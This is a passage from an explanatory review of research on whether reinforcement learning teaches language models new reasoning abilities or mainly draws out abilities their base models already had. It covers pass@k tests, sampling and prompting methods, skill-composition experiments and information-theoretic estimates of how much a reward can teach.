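The models in the study were also small. In their conference presentation, Yue and colleagues reported the same pattern in a preliminary check on Magistral Medium, a June 2025 reasoning model from the French company Mistral that they considered close to the frontier. They limited their conclusion to RLVR as the open-source community then practised it. Repeating the test on today's leading models would require their base models, which the companies have not released. Some researchers who trained small models for longer got contrary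 results, and the best known of these studies is ProRL.

### Better sampling

If the ability is already in the base model, it should be possible to get it out without RL. Aayush Karan and Yilun Du tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) by changing only how the model chooses its answers. They aimed to choose each answer with probability proportional to pᵅ, where p is the probability of the whole answer under the base model and α is a number such as 4.

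Lowering the temperature also raises probabilities to a power, but one token at a time, which can give different results. For example, a model might begin its answer with "Suppose" 60% of the time and then choose equally among six continuations, so that each complete answer has a probability of 10%. The other 40% of the time it begins with "Let" and always continues in the same way. With a power of 4 applied to each token, the model picks "Suppose" 84% of the time. With the same power applied to whole answers, it picks the "Let" answer 98% of the time, since 0.4⁴ is far larger than six times 0.1⁴. Applying the power to whole answers therefore favours lines of reasoning that stay probable to the end.

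Nobody can list all possible answers, so Karan and Du used a random search. The model writes part of an answer, then rewrites everything after a randomly chosen point. The search keeps either the old or the new version, with odds that favour the one to which the model assigns higher probability, and repeats the process many times. On MATH, they reported results close to those of GRPO, without further training or any reward.

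A later test was less favourable. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, applied the method with its original settings to three newer base models, which they had also trained with GRPO. On 500 MATH problems, the method added 2.4 to 3.5 points, while RL added about 13 points to each model. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the method brought no consistent gain, while RL roughly doubled the 4-billion-parameter model's score.

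Long answers seem to be part of the difficulty. On AIME, the search raised the share of responses with no final answer from 12% to 22%, and the share that ended by repeating themselves from 7% to 13%. The ordinary sampling also used a low temperature, which is already a mild form of sharpening, so there was less to gain. Better sampling evidently recovers some of what RL adds on easier problems, but not on harder ones.

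### Random changes to the weights

Another way to search is to alter the model itself. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, made 5,000 copies of a pretrained model and added small random numbers to each copy's weights. They scored every copy on 200 training problems, kept the best 50, and combined their answers to each new problem by voting. On GSM8K this raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model from 58.8% to 76.4%, and of a 3-billion-parameter one from 79.8% to 87.1%. Across mathematics, programming and chemistry, the method mostly matched or beat PPO (an older RL algorithm) and GRPO with the same amount of training computation.

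Random changes to an untrained network's parameters do nothing useful, but pretraining seems to put a model near many parameter settings that are good at something. Larger models have a higher proportion of such settings nearby. Among Qwen models, the share of random changes that left the GSM8K score as good or better rose from 0% at half a billion parameters to 64% at 32 billion. Most of the improved copies got better at one task and worse at others.

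Part of the gain came only from better formatting. Under a strict checker, the 3-billion-parameter model's vote was right on 86.7% of GSM8K problems. Of that, 19 points came from fixing the format of answers that the original model had already worked out, and about 12 came from problems it had got wrong. Gan and Isola found that format also accounted for much of GRPO's gain.

The comparison also favours the 50-model method, since 50 models vote on each question while the RL-trained model usually answers once. When the RL-trained models voted over 50 attempts, their scores rose, to about 79% on an arithmetic puzzle. However, training one model to imitate the 50 can remove most of the extra computation. A single 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the best 50 copies' answers reached 74.9%.

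The experiment suggests that gradient updates are optional for this kind of gain. It still relied on rewards, because Gan and Isola chose the best 50 copies by scoring their answers against the correct ones. This is trial and error with selection by reward, applied to whole models instead of attempts. The gains level off as the number of copies grows, which Gan and Isola take as a possible sign that larger improvements lie further from the original model, where guessing would stop working.

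### Two tokens

The smallest intervention is to write the start of the model's reply. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) looked for two-token openings that would improve the rest of the reply. For each base model, they listed its 20 most likely openings, had it finish 16 answers from each opening on 30 problems, and chose the opening whose final answers agreed most often, which required no correct answers.

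For Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter base model, the best opening was a full stop and two line breaks followed by "Okay", which raised the score on MATH from 42% to 78%. The version trained with RL scored 75%. For Qwen's 14-billion-parameter base model, "Alright" and a comma raised the score from 72% to 87%, about the same as its RL-trained counterpart.

RL had been making the same change, raising the probability of the "Okay" opening from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo and that of the "Alright" opening from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen. The predictions of the RL-trained and base models differed most in the first two tokens and largely matched after that. On Olmo, the base model did as well as the RL-trained model when it continued from an opening the RL-trained model had written.

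The likely reason is that "Okay" opens 83% of the machine-written examples of reasoning in Olmo's mid-training data. To test this, Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout that data and repeated the mid-training on a smaller scale. The new model scored 37% on MATH when made to begin with "Chicken", about the same as with "Okay". A model trained on the unedited text scored 2% when made to begin with "Chicken".

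The result depends on what the base model had already been trained on. Developers usually get machine-written reasoning from models that have had RL. If that is true of the reasoning text in Olmo's training data, Olmo learned to reason partly by imitating those models, and the opening brought out a habit that originally came from their RL. Wang and colleagues found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B, an older model trained on less of this material, and they warn that the effect may be especially strong in models trained on synthetic reasoning. The experiment therefore supports the view that RL elicits ability in such models, but it can't show that imitating human text alone would have been enough.

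### Which decisions change

On harder problems, the opening accounts for only part of the gain from RL. Zhang and colleagues tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. It scored 10.0%, and RL raised its score to 19.3%. Making the base model start with "Alright" produced about a third of that gain, raising its score to 13.2%.

They then combined the two models by comparing their most likely next tokens at each position. If these matched, the base model generated the next token as usual. If they differed, the RL-trained model's token was used. This happened at only about 4% of positions, yet the combined model scored 18.4%, achieving 90% of RL's gain. The substitutions affected much more of the text than those positions because the base model had to continue from each one. Its answers grew from about 3,200 tokens to 6,200, close to the RL-trained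 model's 6,500.

The improvement depended on which tokens the RL-trained model chose as well as where it disagreed with the base model. When the researchers kept the same opening and positions but used the base model's most likely token, the score was 14.7%. Imitating RL's habits with fixed rules, such as inserting "Wait" after a formula whenever the model was about to start a new section, cut the score to 4.5%. The RL-trained model uses "Wait" almost six times per answer, but the word helps only in the right places.

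The combined model also kept more variety than the RL-trained one. With 256 attempts at each problem, it solved 67.5% of the problems, while the RL-trained model solved 61.4% and the base model 61.6%. The base model thus caught up with the RL-trained one, which repeats Yue and colleagues' finding on a newer model. Random guessing would solve 23% of AIME problems in 256 attempts, though, so part of all three figures may be luck. The combined model's lead over the base model could also be due to chance.

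This method traces RL's contribution to a few hundred choices in each answer, but it doesn't remove the need for RL, because it needs the RL-trained model at every step. Constantin Venhoff and colleagues had argued for something similar in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025). They grouped the steps in reasoning models' answers into types, such as checking a result or going back to an earlier point. For each type, they found a change to the base model's internal activity that makes it take that kind of step. They then used the reasoning model to select which type to switch on and when, while the base model wrote the text.

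On GSM8K and MATH, intervening on about 12% of tokens, without changing any weights, closed up to 91% of the gap between base and reasoning models. Venhoff and colleagues concluded that RL mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it can already perform, whereas distillation can add new ones. This fits the difference that Yue and colleagues found.

Whether learning when to do something counts as a new ability depends partly on how "ability" is defined. A chess beginner knows every legal move but not which one to play, yet few people would say that a grandmaster's training only brought out what the beginner already knew.

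### What changes inside the model

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, looked for what reinforcement learning changes in a model's internal activity. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks that activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to something a person can recognise. They trained a single autoencoder on activity from the base model and all its later versions together, because a separate one for each stage of training would produce features that don't match up.

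In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, RL on mathematics substantially changed about ten features, mostly near the output. The features that strengthened responded to arithmetic signs, the edges of formulas and breaks between steps, while those that weakened responded to the objects and units in the problem. About 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 training steps.

Du and colleagues then strengthened the same features in the base model by hand. Its score, which counts only correct answers in the required format, rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% for the RL-trained model. They say this kind of intervention recovers about 80% of RL's gain. But most of that gain came from formatting, since the share of answers in the required format rose from 9% to 60% while accuracy regardless of format changed only modestly.

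They also ran a small pass@k test on a Qwen model specialised in mathematics. They found 29 GSM8K problems that the base model got wrong when it always chose its likeliest token, and that it got right after RL. Then they sampled 64 answers to each from the base model:

| Attempts | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model solves the problem | 23.5% | 60% | 78% | 91% | 97% | 100% |

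The base model could solve all 29 problems, and a single try succeeded almost a quarter of the time. It had looked incapable of solving them because of one unlucky answer on each, so they provide little evidence about problems it almost never solves.

The same study also has evidence on the other side. When the researchers trained the first model for another 2,000 steps, its accuracy regardless of format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which better formatting can't explain. They also found features tied to arithmetic reasoning. Removing these features badly hurt the model's mathematics, but adding them to the base model recovered little of RL's gain. Short RL runs may therefore be misleading, because formatting changes come first and reasoning improves more slowly.

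### The argument from readable reasoning

Steven Byrnes finds evidence in the text of models' chains of thought. A model that learns by imitating human writing will produce readable reasoning. RLVR usually rewards only the final answer, so the reward does nothing to keep the reasoning readable. If RL had mostly shaped these models, Byrnes argues, one would expect their reasoning to drift towards whatever private code works best, and in the extreme to look like random tokens. Their reasoning has become odd in places, but people can still mostly follow it. Byrnes infers that RL has changed the models little compared with imitation, though he accepts that the change matters a great deal in practice.

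One weakness of this evidence is that developers use other methods besides the reward to make reasoning readable. R1-Zero's reasoning became harder to read, and DeepSeek used imitation to make R1's clearer. Such measures may partly explain why a released model writes clear English. Zhang and colleagues' model is a cleaner case because it had no supervised fine-tuning, and most of its answers began with the same readable phrase.

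Critics have also replied that a model can express new strategies in readable text. It does much of its calculation between tokens, and only the result appears in the text. A mathematician can similarly write notes in plain language about an idea that began as a hunch without words. AlphaGo Zero's games are recorded in the same notation as human games, and the notation doesn't show that the program taught itself to play.

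Byrnes accepts that a model could acquire some new strategies in this way. He denies only that RL could transform it completely while its reasoning stayed readable, and points out that a teenager who becomes a research mathematician ends up writing notes her younger self couldn't have read. This reasonably limits how much RL can have changed a model whose reasoning is still readable, but smaller changes can matter. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, three quarters of the tokens that the base model borrowed in a set of newly solved problems were ordinary changes of wording that no reader would have found foreign. Over the full set of problems, such substitutions nearly doubled the score.

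## Evidence that reinforcement learning builds new abilities

Yue and colleagues' own RL run lasted 450 steps, and their base model could already solve most of the test problems within 256 attempts. Longer training on less familiar tasks might give a different result. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following. Accuracy rose most on logic puzzles, from about 4% to 59%.

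Liu and colleagues compared the models by giving each up to 256 attempts per problem. They reported that the RL-trained model did better even on tasks where the starting model failed "regardless of the number of attempts". One of these was BoxNet, a planning puzzle about moving coloured boxes across a grid to matching targets. The starting model solved none of the BoxNet problems and the RL-trained model solved about 8%, although its training had not included BoxNet.

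Even 256 failures are weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem, since a model with a 0.5% chance of success per attempt would fail that often 28% of the time. The starting model was also one of the small models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's reasoning, not a base model in the usual sense, so it had already imitated a model trained with RL.

A larger model did better on BoxNet. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave a 14-billion-parameter Qwen base model 1,024 attempts per problem, and it solved 34.0%. RL on mathematics alone raised this to 51.0%, and raised single-attempt success from 3.8% to 9.9%. On most mathematics tests, though, the same kind of training raised single-attempt success but lowered the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts, as Yue and colleagues had found. RL widened the range of problems the model could solve mainly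 on tasks where the base model rarely succeeded.

### Combining known skills

On ordinary benchmarks, nobody knows which skills a model already has. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* by inventing the skills. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of characters and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. One function removes repeated neighbouring characters, and another puts « and » around each character. Applying them to "aab" in that order gives «a»«b», and the opposite order gives «a»«a»«b».

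The researchers first taught a Llama model with 8 billion parameters what each function does. They collected correct worked answers while the prompt showed the function's code, then fine-tuned the model on those answers with the code removed. Next they trained copies of this model in different ways and tested them on combinations of functions that this later training had not used:

| Further training | Two functions combined | Three functions combined |
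|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | under 25% | near 0% |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers to two-function problems | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| RL on two-function problems | 64% | 27% |

RL that included two-function problems also raised accuracy on four-function problems from about 1% to 15%. More attempts did not help the starting model catch up on the harder problems. On five-function problems, the RL-trained model's lead grew from about 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024, while on problems with one or two functions the lead shrank as attempts increased. Yuan and colleagues therefore suggest that earlier studies found no new skills because they tested tasks that the base models could already solve with enough attempts.

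The models' mistakes also changed. On three-function problems, more than half of the starting model's answers dealt with only one function. After RL on two-function problems, this mistake disappeared, and most of the remaining errors were slips in applying a single function. The habit of working through a combination also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. In a model that had learned the basics of Countdown, RL on strings alone raised the share of three-number puzzles solved from 17% to 35%. A model without those basics did not improve after the string training.

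This is good evidence that RL taught the model to do something it did not do before. It is weaker evidence that the idea was new to the model, since Llama had surely seen nested function calls in its pretraining text. Fine-tuning on single functions may even have taught it to ignore nesting. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports an experiment in which the imitation data included some two-part problems, and RL then extended the model's skill to problems with three to five parts. Without the two-part problems, RL brought no improvement, although the model had every separate skill it needed.

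Other studies support the finding that RL problems should combine skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, while training on separate skills did not reliably help with combined tasks. *Composition-RL* (2026) describes joining pairs of existing problems so that solving the second requires the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 69%, compared with 40% after ordinary RL, and a 30-billion-parameter model scored 78%, compared with 58%. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that RL on small Countdown puzzles helped models solve puzzles with more numbers and puzzles whose solutions had unfamiliar structures. The models still struggled when the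 solution was a long, lopsided chain of operations.

### From no successes to nearly all

A model can't learn a task through RL if every attempt fails, but in *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) found a way around this for some tasks. They adapted Manufactoria, an old computer game about building factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. A typical problem asks for a factory that accepts only robots whose tape contains a certain sequence of colours. The researchers invented a programming language for the factories, so no model could have seen solutions in it during pretraining.

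A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts each. RL with a pass-or-fail reward made no progress. The researchers then gave each program partial credit equal to the share of test cases it passed. This helped at first, but progress stopped after about 100 steps, with fewer than one program in 10,000 fully correct.

Training succeeded with a short period of partial credit followed by a return to the pass-or-fail reward. For about 450 more steps, the model solved fewer than 1% of problems per attempt. Accuracy then rose sharply to nearly 100%, and the finished model could solve every test problem.

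The number of correct programs per step helps explain the quiet period. Each step used 48 problems with 16 attempts each, or 768 attempts. At a success rate of one in 10,000, the model would produce a correct program about once every 13 steps. A 0.5% success rate would barely show up on an ordinary test, but it would give RL about four correct programs per step to learn from. Partial credit took the model from practically no successes to a few.

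This recipe doesn't always work. On another family of Manufactoria problems, partial credit rose a little, but the model never wrote a fully correct program. Practising on easier problems first helped only when the easier problems used similar reasoning. Problems about recognising colour patterns prepared the model for the target task, but equally difficult problems that treated colours as binary digits did not.

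Sun and colleagues also trained the Qwen model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. After practising features such as gravity and a moving container separately, it succeeded on unseen combinations 60% to 70% of the time, compared with almost never before RL. It still failed on problems with an unfamiliar kind of motion, such as a perfectly repeating path. *OMEGA* (2025) reports much less carry-over in mathematics. Models that had mastered two skills separately usually failed on problems that needed both. Sun and colleagues' explanation for the difference is that two pieces of a program can often simply be joined, while combining two mathematical ideas may take a further idea.

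### Twenty right steps in a row

Byrnes's objection to ProRL's claim applies to much of this evidence. Suppose a problem takes 20 correct steps, and the base model gets each one right with probability 0.1. It solves the whole problem with probability 0.1²⁰, or about once in 10²⁰ attempts. If RL raises the probability of each step to 0.95, the model succeeds 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% of the time. On a pass@k test, the model would go from complete failure to regular success, even though the base model could already take every step.

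The effect grows quickly with the length of the task:

| Probability of getting each step right | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10²⁰ | 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ |
| 0.5 | 3% | 1 in a million | 1 in 10³⁰ |
| 0.95 | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 82% | 37% |

Extra attempts do little to make up for unreliable steps. To have a 50% chance of solving a 20-step problem within 256 attempts, a model has to get each step right about 74% of the time. With 1,024 attempts, it still needs about 69%. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) therefore treats pass@k as one practical measure of which full solutions a model can reach, but warns against equating the two.

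Whether going from 0.1 to 0.95 counts as a new ability depends on the definition. Yuan and colleagues define a new skill as a strategy that solves previously unsolvable problems by combining existing abilities, and their definition would probably include this case. Byrnes would call it a large improvement in an old ability. The two sides could still agree about what happened inside the model.

Whether RL teaches new steps or only makes known steps reliable matters for predicting what it can do next. If it only makes known steps reliable, it should help most where people have already written down the steps, and we shouldn't expect it to invent a new field of mathematics. For someone who wants a long task done, though, it doesn't matter whether the improvement counts as a new ability. Many attempts and a checker can replace RL on short problems, as in Yue and colleagues' tests, but no practical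 number of complete attempts is enough on a 20-step problem like Byrnes's. A model that works for hours on a piece of software takes far more than 20 steps, so making each step reliable may matter more than teaching the model new ones.

The example also leaves out how RL could raise those probabilities. The model would never start learning if it were rewarded only for complete solutions to the 20-step problem, so training has to start with shorter problems. At 0.1 per step, the model solves a two-step problem 1% of the time, which is enough to begin learning. As it gets better at each step, it can solve longer problems. Yuan and colleagues' model progressed this way from two functions to four.

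RL can also help by changing which strategy a model tries. Suppose a base model uses method A on 70% of its attempts, B on 25% and C on 5%, and that B and C both work on the training problems while A does not. In the simplified theory of Cheng and colleagues, RL in the limit removes A and keeps B and C in their original proportion, which raises C from 5% to 17% of attempts. On a new problem that only C can solve, the chance of success within ten attempts rises from 40% to 84%. On a new problem that only A can solve, it falls from nearly 100% to zero. The range of solvable problems can therefore grow or shrink without the model learning any new method.

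Cheng and colleagues also looked for new methods, comparing 16 answers from the base model with 16 from its RL-trained version on each of 240 questions. About 13% of the RL-trained model's answers used a method that didn't appear in the base model's answers to the same question. On one programming question, all 16 of the base model's answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the RL-trained model's answers used binary search, a much faster method. But 16 answers are a small sample. If a model uses a method in 10% of its answers, there is a 19% chance that none of the 16 will include it. The base model's training data also surely included binary search.

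### Steps that no training text contained

To find out whether RL can produce a new step, researchers need to know everything the model saw beforehand. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) controlled this by using an artificial language of letters and replacement rules. For example, one rule might replace "ae" with "c", and another might replace "bc" with "a". They pretrained a small model from scratch on text that applied one rule at a time, in both directions. Then they used RL to train it to reduce a long string to a single letter, with a reward of 1 if the steps were in the right format and the final letter was correct.

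The model could write only 256 tokens, and the harder problems needed more ordinary steps than would fit. It could solve them only by finding shortcuts, such as going straight from "bae" to "a". The pretraining text contained no such steps. On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each, while the RL-trained model solved them reliably in 16 attempts. During RL, the model first got better at ordinary steps. Shortcuts began to spread after about 5,000 updates and outnumbered ordinary steps after about 12,500. By the end, the model had found most of the shortcuts it used earlier in training.

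This is the clearest evidence here that RL can build a procedure the model had never seen. Still, each shortcut combines rules the model knew, and the token limit explains part of the pretrained model's failure, since with more tokens it might have finished some problems the slow way. The researchers found a similar result with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on simplifying logic circuits. Within 16 attempts, the RL-trained model found valid short solutions that the version before RL rarely found in 1,024.

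Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers improved faster at first, then levelled off, as it had in Yuan and colleagues' experiment. Because every rule was known, Abdulsalam and colleagues could trace this to invalid steps in some of the answers used for fine-tuning. The reward didn't check intermediate steps, so an answer could include invalid ones and still count as correct if its final letters were right. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed, and an invalid step appears in 1 success and 9 failures. Fine-tuning on the successes teaches the model that step along with the rest of the answer. GRPO gives each success a weight of +1.73 and each failure −0.58, so the step's total weight is 1.73 − 9 × 0.58, or about −3.5, and it becomes less likely. A valid shortcut that appears in 3 successes and 2 failures gets a total of about +4, so it becomes more likely.

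In mathematics experiments by Xiong and colleagues, fine-tuning on successes, which they call RAFT, nearly matched GRPO. RAFT may fall short mainly on problems that require the model to find a new approach, because learning from failures helps most there.

### Between too easy and too hard

The two camps had tested different models, whose pretraining was unknown, on different tasks. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* tested both kinds of task in one controlled experiment. The study trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems, each needing 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. It then ran RL on problems from one difficulty range at a time and tested the resulting models on problems with up to 20 operations. A solution counted only if every step was right, so lucky guesses could not raise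 the score.

On problems like those in pretraining, RL raised the model's score on its first attempt but not its score with 128 attempts, whichever problems the researchers used for RL. Yue and colleagues had found the same. On harder problems, RL raised the score with 128 attempts by up to 42 percentage points. The gains were consistent when the RL problems needed 11 to 14 operations, slightly more than the model had seen in pretraining. The pretrained model sometimes solved these problems within 128 attempts. It almost never solved problems needing 15 or more operations, but RL on the 11-to-14 range improved its results on those too.

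The paper calls this range the model's "edge of competence". This range explains most of the apparent conflict. Pretraining text is full of school and competition mathematics, so a base model given many attempts already does well there and RL has little to add. Factory puzzles in a new language and string problems with made-up functions are nearly absent from that text, so RL has room to extend what the model can do, provided the model sometimes succeeds. ProRL's largest gains also came on less familiar puzzles.

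However, RL needs pretraining to supply something to build on, though in one experiment a little was evidently enough. The same group set word problems in two contexts and varied how often simple problems in one of them appeared in pretraining. RL didn't carry the model's skill over to that context when these problems made up none or only 0.1% of the data. At 1%, RL produced gains of up to 60 points with 128 attempts, and the model could solve even the longest problems in that context.

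These models are tiny and were trained only on word problems, so the percentages won't carry over to a leading model, but the practical advice probably will. The group recommends choosing RL problems that the model fails in one attempt but solves when given many, and choosing again as it improves, since problems that were too hard then become solvable.

### Help from a teacher

Training on a few solutions from a stronger model can bring a model closer to solving problems beyond its current limit. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave each of five models 256 attempts at every training problem. For each model, they picked ten problems that it solved only after many attempts and ten that it narrowly failed to solve. A stronger model wrote solutions to these, and the researchers fine-tuned the weaker model on them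 before running GRPO on a suitable range of problems. They did this three times, measuring the model's limit again each time.

The share of problems solved within 256 attempts, averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH, rose by 9.8 percentage points over the original models. With ordinary RL, it fell by 0.5 points. Training each model took only a few dozen teacher-written solutions, far fewer than ordinary distillation uses. The gain shows that a little imitation can give RL new reasoning to reinforce, but not that RL alone can go past the base model's limit, because the teacher supplied reasoning the model hadn't found.

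*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a starker difference in another experiment, on chains of four string functions. RL from the start stayed below 3% accuracy, while imitation training on combined examples reached about 40%. Adding RL after imitation training raised accuracy to about 50%, using half as many tokens in total as RL from the start.

Very small models may lack the strategies that RL could strengthen. Chen, Li and Niu (2025), in *rSIM*, trained Qwen models of three sizes with GRPO, an RL algorithm, and counted signs of strategies such as checking an answer or splitting up a problem. The models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters showed some of these signs before training, showed them more often afterwards and became more accurate. The 0.5-billion-parameter models showed none and improved little. In one run, the reward rose to about 0.3 and then fell to zero.

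Size and strategies changed together in this comparison, so either could be the cause. The researchers then had a second small model choose one of nine human-written strategies at each step and trained the two models together with RL. With this help, a half-billion-parameter model matched a plain 14-billion-parameter one on the MATH benchmark. Evidently, size alone had not prevented the small model from learning, and part of what it lacked was human advice about how to proceed.

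### Why a reward at the end can run out

A mathematical result explains why the base model matters so much. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) defines a base model's *likelihood quantile*, Q(ε), using the model's probability of answering each problem correctly. If these probabilities are listed from lowest to highest, Q(ε) is the one a share ε of the way up the list. For example, if the model has at most a one-in-a-million chance on the hardest 5% of problems and a better chance on the rest, Q(0.05) is one in a million.

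Suppose developers want to reduce the error rate to ε, and the reward arrives only when an answer is complete. The number of answers that the checker has to judge then grows roughly as

(1/Q(ε) + 1/ε) / γ²

Here γ measures how clearly the right next token stands out from the wrong ones. In the example, 1/Q is a million and 1/ε is 20, so almost all the effort goes into finding the first correct answers to the hardest problems.

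A model that knows nothing about a problem has to choose at random. With k options at each of N steps, it gets the full answer right with probability 1/kᴺ, so the number of attempts it needs grows exponentially with the length of the answer. Ten options at each of 20 steps would take 10²⁰ attempts, the number in Byrnes's example. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu proved that, in the worst case, no algorithm can avoid this exponential growth if it starts from the same base model and gets rewards only at the end of an answer.

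A reward after every step removes the exponential growth. Once the checker has confirmed a step, the model can keep it and search only for the next one. That takes about ten tries per step, or 200 in total, and in general the number of checks is proportional to N times k.

The proof covers a simplified model in which only the last layer learns, each problem has exactly one correct answer, and a perfect checker judges every step. Real problems usually have many acceptable solutions, which makes success more likely. In the proof's worst case, practising solvable problems helps little with the others, whereas Yuan and colleagues' model got better at long combinations by practising short ones. The formula is therefore more useful as a warning about hard problems unlike anything the model can do than as a forecast for RL in general.

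The two researchers also compared Qwen3-8B with its base version on 500 MATH problems. Further training raised the quantile over most of the range, but for the hardest problems it was zero in both models. This agrees with Yue and colleagues' finding on familiar mathematics. However, the estimate comes from a limited number of attempts, so the true probability of success on those problems may be small rather than zero.

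Rewards for single steps are hard to get outside programming. A program's test cases easily give partial credit, which let Sun and colleagues' model improve from a success rate of zero, although passing half the tests doesn't reveal which line is wrong. In mathematics, Sun and colleagues note, grading intermediate steps takes a lot of resources and is hard to scale. A step-by-step checker can also be useful without any RL. In Byrnes's example, a base model would finish the 20-step problem in about 200 tries if each step could be checked before it moved on.

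## How much a model can learn from a reward

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu counted the attempts that RL needs. In late 2025, other writers measured in bits how much a model can learn from each attempt. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, argued in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that the move from pretraining to RL had cut the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

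### Bits per token and bits per attempt

A learner gains −log₂ p bits of information when it observes an event it thought had probability p. A fair coin landing heads gives one bit, and an event with a one-in-1,000 chance gives about ten.

At the start of pretraining, a model can't predict the next token, so seeing the right one out of about 100,000 possible tokens supplies about 16 bits. Once the model has learned how common each token is, the next token supplies about 11 bits. The preceding text makes the next token easier to predict, and Ord estimates that each token supplies about 3 bits for most of training. He checked this against GPT-4, which he estimated had a trillion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens. At 32 bits each, a trillion parameters take up about 30 trillion bits, or 3 bits per training token. The match surprised him, but it is only loose support because a parameter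 stored in 32 bits may hold less than 32 bits of knowledge.

In RL with a pass-or-fail reward, the model writes a whole attempt and then finds out only whether it succeeded. If its chance of success is p, the average information per attempt is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This reaches its maximum of one bit at p = 50%, where the result is hardest to predict. At 10% it is 0.47 bits and at 1% it is 0.08. Dividing by the length of the attempt gives the bits per token:

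| Tokens in one attempt | Bits per token at 50% success | Bits per token at 1% success | Pretraining's 3 bits, compared with RL at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.00008 | 3,000 times as much |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.000008 | 30,000 times |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.00000008 | 3,000,000 times |

Longer tasks give the model less information per token because it writes more tokens for a single verdict. DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens on an AIME problem in its first version and about 23,000 in its May 2025 version. Ord guesses that OpenAI's o3 wrote about a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour and a half, which it completed about half the time. If a company trained a model on month-long projects with one pass-or-fail verdict each, the model would get at most one bit per month of work.

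Going back to short, easy tasks doesn't solve the problem. A model that already succeeds 99% of the time gets only 0.08 bits per attempt, because success is expected. Many practical uses need better reliability than that, so the last stretch of training also provides little information per attempt.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel stressed the opposite end, where the model almost always fails. Suppose an untrained model has to continue "The sky is". Imitation supplies the right word, which is worth 16 bits. With RL, the model guesses among 100,000 tokens, and an average guess supplies about 0.0002 bits. It would need about 300,000 guesses to have a 95% chance of hitting "blue" at least once. The verdict on a guess can't supply more information than the right answer does, because anyone who knows the answer can work out whether the guess would have passed. For a model that gives three possible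 answers probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, seeing the answer supplies 1.49 bits on average, and guessing and checking supplies 0.91. Patel first suggested that RL supplies more information than imitation once the success rate passes 50%, but readers corrected this.

R1-Zero's rewards supplied at most 5.3 million bits of information over 5.3 million attempts, less than a typical phone photo contains. Its pretraining supplied about 44 trillion bits, at 3 bits per token. RL took roughly 4% as many GPU-hours as pretraining, so each GPU-hour of pretraining supplied about 300,000 times as much information as one of RL. Even so, the rewards were enough to raise the model's AIME 2024 score fivefold.

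The one-bit limit comes from the pass-or-fail reward, so it doesn't apply to every kind of RL. AlphaGo Zero learned from the probabilities its search assigned to all the legal moves in every position, which carry much more information than the result of the game. Partial credit also raises the limit. Ord notes that a reward recorded as a 32-bit number could in theory supply 32 bits, though he doubts that a model could use more than a few of them.

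### What more computation buys

In a later article, *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord estimated how much additional RL improves a model's ability. His main evidence was two charts from OpenAI's announcement of o1. One plots the model's AIME score against the computation used for RL, and the other plots it against the computation used to think about each problem. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, but Ord worked out that both axes are logarithmic and that each spans a factor of about 100.

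Over that range, more thinking raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%, while more RL raised it from about 33% to 66%. The gain from RL was about half as large, so RL needs about twice as many tenfold increases to match the gain from thinking. By this reading, 10,000 times the RL improves the score as much as 100 times the thinking. In a chart from the launch of o3, the score rose from about 26% to 88% as RL grew 10,000-fold, which fits this pattern.

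Ord then extended the comparison to pretraining. According to two earlier estimates, 100 times the pretraining, about the jump from one GPT generation to the next up to GPT-4, helps about as much as 1,000 times the thinking. By Ord's estimate, RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as thinking for the same gain, so matching that jump would take six tenfold increases, or 1,000,000 times the RL.

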